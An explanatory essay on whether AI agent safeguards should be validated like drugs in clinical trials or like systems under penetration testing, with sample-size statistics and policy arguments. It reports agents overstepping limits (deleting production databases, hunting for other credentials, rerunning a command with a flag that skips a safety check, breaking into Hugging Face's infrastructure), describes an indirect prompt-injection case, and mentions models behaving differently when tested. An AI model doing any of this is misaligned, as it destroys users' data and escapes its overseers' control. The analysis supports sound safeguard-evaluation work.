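# Security engineering or clinical trials: which precedent fits the validation of AI agent safeguards

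## What is being validated, and the two traditions that could do it

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email account, over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice a person can ignore, an agent can carry out a bad plan itself by deleting files, sending money or changing a system that customers are using. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are mechanisms meant to stop or limit an agent's harmful actions. Validating a safeguard means gathering evidence that it works well enough to rely on. The field has no settled method for this, but two older traditions could provide one. Researchers in medicine and driving automation estimate how often harm occurs in a defined population. Security engineers pay people to try to break a system, and they monitor the system once it is in use.

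### A coding agent and a production database

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a login error in a test copy of a company's software. The agent can run any command the developer could, including one that would delete the production database, the live one that holds customers' records. Several safeguards might prevent the deletion or limit the damage. A permission prompt shows the developer each command and waits for approval. An action classifier, usually a second AI model, checks each command before it runs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Backups let the company restore the data after a deletion.

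Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has both prompts and a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that a plausible excuse cannot influence the decision. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. The classifier checks shell commands that could change anything else. Anthropic also offers a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from everything outside it, but users have to configure it for each new capability.

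Something close to this example happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports founder Jeremy Crane's account that a coding tool called Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. In Railway's version, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token (a stored credential) on the user's machine, and the token had the widest permissions Railway grants. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deletion as a reasonable step.

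As a safeguard, Railway gave customers who deleted a volume of data through the dashboard 48 hours to undo it. The older programming interface that the agent called had no such delay, so a tester who checked the undo function through the dashboard would have passed the safeguard. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports Crane's complaint that the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, but Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, and extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

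In a similar case in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes another from September 2026 (a junction is a folder that points to a different folder). These reports prove that such losses can happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

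### Three sources of harm

The same deletion can come about in different ways, and evidence about one of them may be worthless for another.

The simplest kind of failure is accidental, where harm arises in ordinary use without anyone intending it. For example, an agent mistakes the production database for the test copy and erases it. Anthropic describes such honest mistakes as misjudging the "blast radius", the range of things an action will affect. In the PocketOS case, when Crane questioned the agent, it replied that it had guessed instead of verifying. That reply fits the facts, but it is weak evidence because a model's account of its own behaviour is generated text like the rest of its output.

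An outsider can also cause the deletion on purpose. The typical method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read so that it acts against its user. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, describes a user who asks a coding assistant to find popular projects and set one up. The attacker has added a line to one project's description file instructing any AI that reads it to download and run a program. The assistant reads the file, treats the line as part of its task and runs the program. Dehghantanha calls this the indirect form, as opposed to a user typing hostile instructions directly, and points out that the attacker may never use the agent. Attackers may also tamper with the software packages that the agent installs, or take over an email or storage service that it trusts. Unlike an accident, each of these involves an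 attacker who deliberately looks for the worst input and can look again after a failure.

In the remaining case, the agent goes beyond the user's limits to complete its task. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and keeps an internal log of examples. One agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another agent's command to release software failed a preliminary safety check, so the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. The extreme case is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own.

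Overreach shares features with both accidents and attacks. Because nobody wants the harm, it occurs at some rate in ordinary use, as accidents do. But the agent that skipped the safety check had found a way around a safeguard with no attacker present, which an accident would do only by luck. Real cases also mix the categories. At PocketOS, the agent's use of a credential it had come across looks like overreach, while its misjudgment of what the command would destroy looks like a mistake.

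### Trials and miles

Conventional software testing covers part of the problem. A conventional test feeds a component a known input and checks the output. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on the validation of agents and identified five assumptions behind such tests that hold less well for agents. These are that the same test gives the same result each time, that tests of the parts support claims about the whole, that engineers can write down exactly what correct behaviour is, that a test environment can stand in for the real one, and that a system which was correct at release stays correct. The PocketOS deletion illustrates the problem with testing parts. The token was valid and Railway's interface carried out an authenticated request as designed, but the combination destroyed the data. The literature covers these problems unevenly, with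 105 of the papers classed as mainly about behaviour and only 14 as mainly about whether evidence holds up over time.

If an agent behaves differently on repeated runs, a single pass means little, and the natural measure is its pass rate. Medicine has long experience with measuring rates. *Step 3*, a public guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes the sequence of trials for a new drug.

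| Phase | Participants | Length | What it yields | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | A dose that people tolerate, and its immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More safety data and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | The size of the benefit, and most of the safety data | 25 to 30% |
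| 4, after approval | Several thousand patients | Varies | Further data on safety and best use | Does not apply |

According to a summary from the University of North Carolina, phase 2 tests whether a drug seems to work, and phase 3 tests whether it does. In a typical phase 3 trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or the existing treatment, and count outcomes in each group. The result is a difference between two rates, with a margin of error, for the kind of patient who took part. The regulator then decides whether to approve the drug based on the whole file.

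Monitoring continues after approval because 3,000 people are too few to reveal every harm. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear among them. Phase 4 studies fill some of the gap. The regulator requires some of these studies and the manufacturer agrees to others, according to Texas Woman's University's *Clinical Trials Phases*. Post-market surveillance also collects reports of suspected harm from doctors and patients. These reports can reveal an effect that no trial was large enough to find, but they provide only a count of cases, without a reliable count of the people who took the drug.

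The FDA has been requiring less evidence to approve drugs. In its guide, the agency still asks for two large controlled trials. In February 2026 it made one trial the default while collecting more data after approval, according to BioPharma Dive, and in June it issued draft guidance on how one trial with confirmatory evidence can suffice. The FDA's practice had changed earlier. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one. Using drug approval as the standard for AI has long been disputed, and anyone who proposes it needs to say which version of drug approval they mean.

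Medical researchers also distinguish efficacy, the effect of a treatment under controlled conditions, from effectiveness, its effect in ordinary use. A pill may work well in a trial where nurses check every dose and do much less for patients who forget half of their doses. Permission prompts have the same weakness. A study of developers who read every command carefully would measure the prompt's efficacy, and those developers would probably catch a command that deletes the production database. But users approve 97% of the prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove inattention. Inattention is more plausible given that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with permission checks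 switched off, so the prompts do not appear and cannot protect anyone.

Driving automation is tested in a similar order, with miles in place of patients. Engineers begin by staging situations on a closed track, such as a dummy pedestrian stepping into the road, and record a pass or fail for each. Next, the car drives on public roads with a trained person ready to take over. Engineers can then calculate miles per takeover, which depends on how nervous the person is as well as how good the car is. Once cars run without supervision, the company can report crashes or injuries per million miles and compare these rates with those of human drivers on similar roads. The miles are the exposure, the amount of activity in which a crash could have happened.

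Agents have no agreed unit of exposure. It could be a command, a task or a working session, and the choice changes how high the same risk appears. If an agent attempts one destructive command in every 10,000 and a session contains 200 commands, about one session in 50 includes an attempt.

### Attackers for hire

Security engineers, by contrast, start from the worry that somebody is looking for a way in. In a penetration test, the owner of a system hires a team and agrees with it on the targets, rules and dates. The team attacks the system and then reports the flaws it found, usually with a severity rating and the steps to reproduce each one. The owner repairs the flaws, and the team may come back to check the repairs. Anthropic had Claude Code's classifier tested in roughly this way in a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company. In the database example, a team might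 plant instructions in a bug report and see whether the agent reads them, issues the deletion and gets it past the classifier.

A penetration test produces a list of flaws. The list's length depends on the team's skill and the hours the owner paid for, so a short list can mean a strong system or a weak effort. The test also ends when the time runs out, even if there are flaws left to find. It does not quantify the residual risk, which is the danger that remains once testing has stopped finding failures.

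A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Anyone who follows the rules may try, the system's owner checks each report, and the payment generally rises with the severity of the flaw. The owner gets a stream of reports and, indirectly, some idea of how hard flaws are to find at a given price. A bounty can run for as long as the owner keeps paying.

Threat monitoring assumes that some attacks will get through. Analysts and automated tools watch the live system and its attackers for as long as the system runs, investigate anything that looks wrong and cut off access when necessary. This work produces alerts, confirmed incidents and response times. Dehghantanha proposes the time taken to contain an incident as one measure for agents. In the example, a monitor might flag a request to delete a volume made with a token normally used to deploy software. A confused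 agent would trigger the same alert as a hijacked one, so monitoring can also detect accidents, provided that its rules are based on the action rather than on signs of an intruder.

### The choice of reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases used as a guide to a new one. An insurer pricing a policy for a 20-year-old can use the record of all drivers, of drivers aged 20, or of drivers with the same model of car, and will arrive at a different price each time. Each record is accurate, but for a different group of drivers.

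The classifier that guards the database raises the same difficulty. Its false negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, but somebody has to decide which harmful actions to collect. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real commands in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of a company. It missed the real commands about three times as often as the artificial attempts.

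A larger choice is whether to treat a safeguard like a drug or like a lock or firewall. Someone who treats the classifier like a drug will accept a measured failure rate as proof, as long as the sample resembles future sessions. Publishing a trial does not change high blood pressure, so last year's patients are a fair guide to next year's. But an attacker can read the published results and look for commands that the sample lacked, so someone who treats the classifier like a lock will consider the same rate irrelevant. For that person, the best available proof is a record of capable people who tried to get through and failed, and it becomes outdated as soon as somebody invents a new technique.

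A clinical trial would measure how often the safeguard fails, while a security test would check whether someone can make it fail. A safeguard can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose that over a year of ordinary sessions the classifier lets through one destructive command in a thousand. An attacker who learns how to produce that one command can use it against many companies in an afternoon, which no one could have predicted from the yearly rate. Conversely, a hired team may spend weeks on planted instructions, find no way through, and never try the harmless request to "clean up old branches", which in one of Anthropic's examples led an agent to try to delete branches from a remote server.

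## Arguments for and against treating AI like a drug

Most of the public dispute about treating AI like a drug is about whether a company should need a regulator's permission to release a whole model, such as GPT or Claude. People rarely mention safeguards. They also tend to confuse controlled trials, which are a kind of evidence, with the legal power to keep a product off the market. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a combination of the two, in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. But a company could run trials of its permission prompts without a regulator, and a regulator could require a penetration test instead of a trial. An argument against a licensing agency may therefore not weaken the case for measuring a safeguard's failure rate.

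### The case for proof before release

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, called for an approval system for AI modelled on the FDA's, as Shibu reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026). According to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he argued that a company must convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which takes a lot of work and something like a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that he had heard the idea at a closed briefing for US senators and liked that it would shift the burden of proof to developers, who now release models and leave everybody else to find out what is wrong with them.

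That part of the argument applies to safeguards with little change. The developer of an agent has the logs, the test results and the staff, while a customer has only the developer's word. Hinton's proposal doesn't specify what the proof should consist of. OpenAI had recently shelved its newest model because tests raised doubts about whether it followed users' instructions and stayed within its permissions, so one company was already making release depend on its own tests.

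The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts for *Safe before sale* (2023), which compares foundation models (general models on which other companies build products) with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. The report recommends requiring approval before sale, at the point when risks can be identified but have not yet spread. It judges bug bounties and complaints insufficient, and notes that the FDA's own incident reports capture fewer risks than its reviews before sale and its monitoring afterwards. The report appeared when GPT-4 was the leading model and few people had given an AI free use of their computer.

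The FDA's practice of reviewing medical software by component suits safeguards better than it suits models. Medical software often contains components from several suppliers. The FDA requires tests of every component, and software of unknown origin must be either tested or isolated from anything critical. A component that has passed once gets a quicker review the next time. Similarly, a reviewer could examine a permission classifier once and let many agents reuse it. The weakness of this scheme, which Mirto and colleagues also found in conventional software testing, is that good components do not guarantee a good system.

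*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the US research group AI Now Institute, focuses on how requiring approval affects what is known about a product. It calls "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. Drug companies were once about as opaque as AI companies are now. They began to study how their products worked because they could not sell them otherwise, and the FDA's own analysis of their data sometimes contradicts their conclusions. The FDA loses much of its leverage over companies once their drugs are on sale.

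The AI Now Institute also criticized AI policy for focusing on harms and neglecting efficacy, or whether a product does what its seller says it does. Efficacy is hard to test in a general-purpose model because its maker seldom makes a specific claim. A safeguard is specifically claimed to stop harmful actions, and if that claim is false, people are relying on protection they do not have. The efficacy argument is therefore stronger for safeguards than for the models it was written about. The argument about information also holds. Anthropic chose to publish the share of prompts that its users approve, but its competitors do not have to do the same.

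### Unknown harms, delay and recall

Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell describe the assumptions behind drug approval. The product is a definite thing, a molecule, a manageable number of known firms make such products, and regulators can see the tests. Above all, the harms are mostly familiar and common enough to count. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so they know how to detect it and have probability models for it.

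Frontier AI fits these conditions badly. Anyone who retrains a model or connects it to new tools may change its risks, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product. The companies that make such changes often lack the expertise and inside information to test the result. For some harms, nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell consider this mismatch and the difficulty of enforcement perhaps the greatest obstacles to treating AI like a drug. They also don't think adversarial testing solves the mismatch, because red teams tend to examine scenarios that people have already imagined, as financial stress tests did before 2008, when none included a severe enough fall in house prices.

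The best reply is partly their own, since they insist that they have not proved drug-style approval impossible. The FDA also did not start with the conditions it now has, and the science of trials developed alongside the law. A 1906 law let the government act only against products already on sale. The law began to require review before sale in 1938, a year after an untested solvent in a medicine killed more than 100 people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962.

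The problem of unknown harms also shrinks when the product is a safeguard. A coding agent can do only what its tools permit, so a developer can list the actions to worry about: deletions, payments, uploads and changes to permissions. The developer cannot list every route to those actions, and whether a given deletion is harmful depends on what the user wanted, but this leaves far fewer unknowns than trying to predict everything a general model might lead to. The objection about modified products still applies in full, because a company that moves a tested classifier to a different agent with a more powerful access token has created an untested system.

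Carpenter and Ezell also warn about approving a product quickly and studying it later. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26. The FDA's recent shift toward a single trial before approval and more data afterward depends on similar promises.

Libertarian critics worry more about delay. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like a drug. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a sequel to a 2023 paper by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson against AI licensing, responds with the example of beta blockers. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites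 estimates that delays to these drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed for approving a harmful drug but not for deaths that earlier approval of a good one would have prevented, so they err towards caution. Drugs also take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often last 10 to 15 months. The essay also objects that approval favours large firms, and that licensing a technology that produces speech may be unconstitutional.

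The Trump administration has so far chosen lighter oversight than drug-style approval. An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). A month later, the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The government finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. An unpublished framework gives the public little of the knowledge that AI Now values in drug approval.

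The comparison between years and months is less fair than it looks, because the 10 to 15 years are counted from a drug's discovery and include laboratory work that has nothing to do with approval. Trials in people are also slow because illnesses take time to progress, whereas a classifier can judge thousands of stored commands overnight. Adversarial testers also struggle with speed and cost. The evaluation company EquiStamp needed unpublished software flaws to build a harder hacking test, and its chief executive told Axios that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

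For safeguards, the strength of the delay argument depends on what is delayed. If a rule holds back an improved classifier, users are stuck with the worse one in the meantime, a small-scale version of the beta blocker delay. If the rule instead bars an agent from running unattended until its safeguard has passed, users lose time and convenience and keep approving commands by hand. They approve commands so readily that this is not a very safe fallback. The point about large firms also applies to safeguards, since a volunteer project could hardly pay for a trial. The free-speech objection has little to do with a mechanism that blocks a shell command.

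Faisal Hoque, a business writer, gives a different reason for doubt in Fast Company's *You can't recall AI like a defective drug*. He argues that drug regulation works because drugs are physical, expensive to develop and slow to change. A new drug costs $1.1 billion on average, so regulators know who the makers are. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can cross borders instantly and can't be recalled. Even when a model stays on its owner's servers, others can extract its abilities. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies had used 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to do this to Claude. Hoque grants that testing before release catches real errors, but he worries that it gives companies a false sense of coverage because they test for malfunction and forget misuse. He wants red teams to look for both.

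Hoque's recall argument is almost backwards for a safeguard on the developer's own servers, because the developer can replace a faulty classifier for every customer at once, faster than any pharmacy could clear its shelves. Railway fixed its undo function this way after the PocketOS deletion. Drug recalls are also less effective than Hoque implies, if the AI Now Institute is right about the FDA's record after it approves a drug. His argument is stronger for models that people download, because whoever runs one can remove the safeguard. An update also can't recover a payment or a leaked customer list, but that is a reason to test a safeguard harder before release, as the drug precedent recommends.

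### Three differences that matter for safeguards

One argument against treating AI like a drug is that an attacker, unlike a disease, may read the trial report and adapt. One reply is that some diseases also adapt to treatment. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so a drug that did well in its trial may fail ten years later, yet regulators still approve antibiotics. A trial therefore doesn't need a target that never changes, but its result may stop holding over time, so somebody has to keep watching for resistance.

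The antibiotic comparison greatly understates the risk from attacks. Bacteria adapt blindly, and only to drugs they have encountered. An attacker can buy the same coding agent, test a thousand phrasings in private, and use one that works in the first real attack. A prompt injection can also be shared as text, while resistance has to spread from patient to patient. These differences don't apply to accidents, because an agent that mistakes the production database for the test copy has not searched for a way past the classifier.

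Even without an attacker, training can fit a model to its tests. One interviewee told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. Carpenter and Ezell also mention the concern that training could teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

The second difference is that the product keeps changing. A molecule stays the same for decades, but a developer may replace the model inside an agent within weeks. Medical devices offer a precedent, because they receive software updates too. The FDA lets a manufacturer file a plan that describes future changes and how it will test each one, and updates that stay within the plan need no new application. Biosimilars, which are near copies of complex biological medicines, offer another precedent. *AI in Medicine* (2026), an article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that laboratory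 comparison with the original can sometimes replace a new efficacy trial, and that the FDA should ask for evidence in proportion to the remaining uncertainty.

A developer could do something similar by rerunning a fixed set of commands after each update, but this has two problems. The first is that small changes add up. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed this with a US rule that admits devices because they resemble earlier ones. After several generations, some devices differed substantially from what the FDA first approved. The second problem is specific to safeguards. If the classifier is the drug, then the agent is the patient, and a new model is a new kind of patient. A plan that covers changes to the classifier does not address this, because the new model's mistakes may look nothing like the stored commands, which came from its predecessor.

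Finally, each deployment has its own tools and permissions. Patients also vary in their age, other illnesses and other medicines, so regulators approve a drug for a stated use and put warnings on the label. A safeguard could carry a similar label, for instance one stating that the evidence covers only coding agents without production credentials. This would be better than claiming that a product is "safe" without qualification.

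The reply has limits. A trial on 3,000 people is informative about millions of others because human bodies work in mostly the same way, whereas two companies' deployments may have little in common except the model. At PocketOS, a single token determined how much the agent could destroy. Doctors also read a drug's label and decide whether the drug suits the patient. AI Now counts doctors and insurers as a second line of defence behind the FDA, and a developer who gives an agent a token has no equivalent. Companies could make deployments more alike, for example with a standard sandbox and fixed permissions, so that a trial of one would be a better guide to the rest.

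### The attacker who knows the defence

Security engineers judge a defence against the strongest attacker who knows how it works. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated an early version of this rule in 1883, when he wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of the whole system except the key. Engineers plan for the strongest attacker because an attacker can usually obtain the product and practise on it, has to succeed only once, and can then pass the method on. Most attackers are clumsy, so the owner would learn little about the one who gets in from a defence's average performance against all of them. Researchers who adapted their attacks to a safeguard have often found it much weaker than a fixed test had suggested.

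Medicine also uses security engineering when the threat is a person. In 1982 somebody put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in the Chicago area, and seven people died. No clinical trial of Tylenol could have measured that risk, and the FDA responded by requiring tamper-resistant packaging. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that the agency's routine oversight concentrates on reliability and accidental misuse. The two precedents therefore differ more in the cause of the harm they address than in the kind of product.

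The main objection to the security premise is that most harm from agents may be accidental. The losses at PocketOS and Replit involved no attacker. If such accidents cause most of the harm, a company that spends its whole safety budget on hired attackers will neglect the main risk to its customers. The premise is also poor for ranking imperfect safeguards. Suppose an expert can get past two classifiers, but one stops ten times as many accidental deletions as the other. Both fail the strongest-attacker standard, so a buyer can't use it to choose between them.

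Accidents may well be more common than attacks, but the evidence is thin. The known cases come mostly from people who noticed that their data had vanished. A thief who copies data leaves nothing missing, so the press probably hears of a smaller share of attacks than of accidents. The share of attacks can also grow, because agents that handle more money will attract more thieves.

Some incidents fit neither description well. In the summer of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a test of its hacking ability and used it to enter the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had already stopped the break-in when, five days later, OpenAI traced it to its own test. Because this was a hacking exercise, it doesn't show how often an ordinary session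 goes wrong. But Hugging Face had to defend itself against a system that was searching for a way in, even though no outside attacker was involved. If capable agents overreach like this in ordinary work, even a company that no one is trying to attack will need safeguards that can withstand a skilled intruder.

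## What a trial and an attack can each prove

Clinical researchers and security engineers both have to interpret tests in which nothing went wrong. Statisticians can use such a result to put an upper limit on the failure rate, as long as future inputs resemble the tested ones. Security engineers can't assume that they will, and most of what an attack can prove is that a safeguard can fail.

### Clean runs and the rule of three

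Suppose a tester puts n actions through a safeguard and sees no failures. Let p be the unknown chance that the safeguard fails on any one action. If the actions are independent of one another, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The tester can then look for the value of p at which so clean a series would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, because a rate that high or higher would produce n clean runs at most one time in 20.

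With 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.1%. An agent service that carries out a million actions a day could have a failure rate just under that limit and still fail about 1,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the tester would need three million clean runs. A single failure during the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n.

The approximation is poor for very small samples. For these, Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact limit, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. In their example, the cancer drug cisplatin permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If researchers add a protective treatment and none of seven patients loses any hearing, they can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson think such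 a result can justify a larger study, but they warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless from the absence of harm in a small group.

Drug companies also use the rule of three for side effects that doctors report only after a drug is on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, regulatory guidance is for companies to estimate the frequency of such an effect from the rule and the size of the trials, because the number of reports is unreliable for this. The estimate can be higher than the true frequency, since a small trial with no cases still gives a large 3/n.

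How much a clean test shows about an agent safeguard depends on whether each run is an ordinary action or a destructive command. If a coding agent attempts a destructive command once in every 10,000 actions, it has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 ordinary actions without attempting one, so the test would probably be clean even with no safeguard installed. If the safeguard is instead tested on 3,000 destructive commands and blocks them all, its false negative rate is below 0.1%. At a million actions a day, the agent would make about 100 destructive attempts, and at most one would get through every ten days or so. But realistic destructive commands are scarce. Anthropic had 52 real cases of overreach for testing its classifier, and even a perfect score on those would have shown only that it misses fewer than about 6% of such cases.

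The runs also have to be independent, and an agent's actions seldom are. Commands in one session share a task, a set of files and an access token. Suppose 3,000 clean commands came from 15 sessions, and whatever causes a failure affects a whole session. The tester then has only 15 independent observations, and as many as 18% of sessions could be failing.

### Comparing runs with and without the safeguard

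Some harm would occur even without the product, and a trial with no comparison group cannot separate that harm from the product's effect. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients who took a painkiller. If none had liver problems, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even without the painkiller, so they added a comparison group of similar size.

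For a randomised trial of a safeguard, the usual formula for the number of runs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the harm rate without the safeguard and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

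If harm occurs in 1% of runs and the safeguard halves it, then p₁ is 0.01, p₂ is 0.005, and each group needs about 4,700 runs. If harm occurs in one run in 10,000 and the safeguard halves it, each group needs about 470,000. For any rare harm that a safeguard halves, the formula reduces to about 47/p₁, so the trial needs enough runs to produce about 70 harmful ones, 47 without the safeguard and half as many with it. A stronger safeguard is easier to test, and one that cuts a 1% harm rate by 90% needs only about 1,100 runs per group.

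A drug company could hardly recruit 940,000 patients, but an agent service with a million actions a day would reach that number on the first day. Finding out which actions did harm is harder, because someone has to check whether the user wanted each deletion.

### The same calculation in miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. The first row below uses the same reasoning as the rule of three, and the last uses a formula similar to the one for two groups.

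| What the test would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
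| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, at 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Smaller improvements take longer to prove, and showing that cars cause 5% fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot prove their cars are safe by test-driving alone before selling them. They recommended adding simulations, staged scenarios and pilot programmes, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in.

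They also considered their mileage figures optimistic because they had treated the human death rate as exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Comparing two uncertain rates takes still more miles. The journal version, *Driving to safety*, adds that developers will keep improving the cars, so the car will change during a long test. Agents have this problem too, even though their developers can collect runs much faster.

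*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's model, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. In RAND's case, the inaccuracy matters most if the cars are much safer than people. For cars that cause 90% fewer deaths, the formula behind the last row of the table requires about 70 million miles. Human drivers would average fewer than one death over that distance, so a car no better than they are would have nearly an even chance of a perfect record. The 275-million-mile figure does not depend on the approximation, and driving 11 billion miles would involve about 100 deaths, enough for the approximation to work well.

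### When an attacker chooses the input

All these calculations assume that future inputs will come from the same mix as the tested ones, but an attacker chooses the input.

Suppose a classifier always misses commands with a certain odd combination of quotation marks, and these make up one in ten million ordinary actions. A test of 3,000 ordinary actions has a 0.03% chance of including one, and even a test of three million would include none about three times out of four. At a million actions a day, these commands would cause one failure every ten days, which a developer worried only about accidents might accept. But an attacker who knows the trick will use it in every attempt, and the classifier will miss them all. The trial's limit of 0.1% was correct for ordinary use, but it did not reveal this weakness.

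A trial still gives some assurance when attackers have little control over the mix of inputs. If they can't make any kind of input more than ten times as common as it was in the trial, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But attackers write prompt injections themselves, so there is usually no such limit on how common they can make a given kind.

Attackers first have to find the input. Someone who sampled ordinary actions at random would need about ten million tries on average, and the service's operator might notice that many. But an attacker who can run a copy of the classifier, or work out how it processes quotation marks, might need a few dozen. The remaining protection therefore depends on how hard the search is, which a trial does not measure.

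### Why nobody can observe security

Attackers and testers can both search for the worst input, but a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, traced this to an asymmetry in what people can observe. One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no amount of trouble-free use shows that it is secure, because an attack may still come later. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident, which did not prove the password secure.

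No observation can refute the claim that a security control is necessary. Suppose a vendor claims that an agent without permission prompts is not secure. To refute this, someone would have to produce a secure agent without prompts, but nobody can observe that an agent is secure. A single successful attack, however, can refute the claim that prompts are sufficient.

New information can thus give people a reason to add a control but never to remove one, so controls pile up. Herley's main example is password advice. Using a different password for every account stops a breach at one company from spreading to others. But a person with 100 accounts and reasonably strong passwords would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is roughly as hard as learning the first 1,362 digits of pi. People can't follow all of the advice, and they have no evidence for deciding which parts to drop. In one survey,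 231 security experts disagreed widely about which recommendations mattered most. Herley considers the waste worst where a control takes human effort each time, as permission prompts do.

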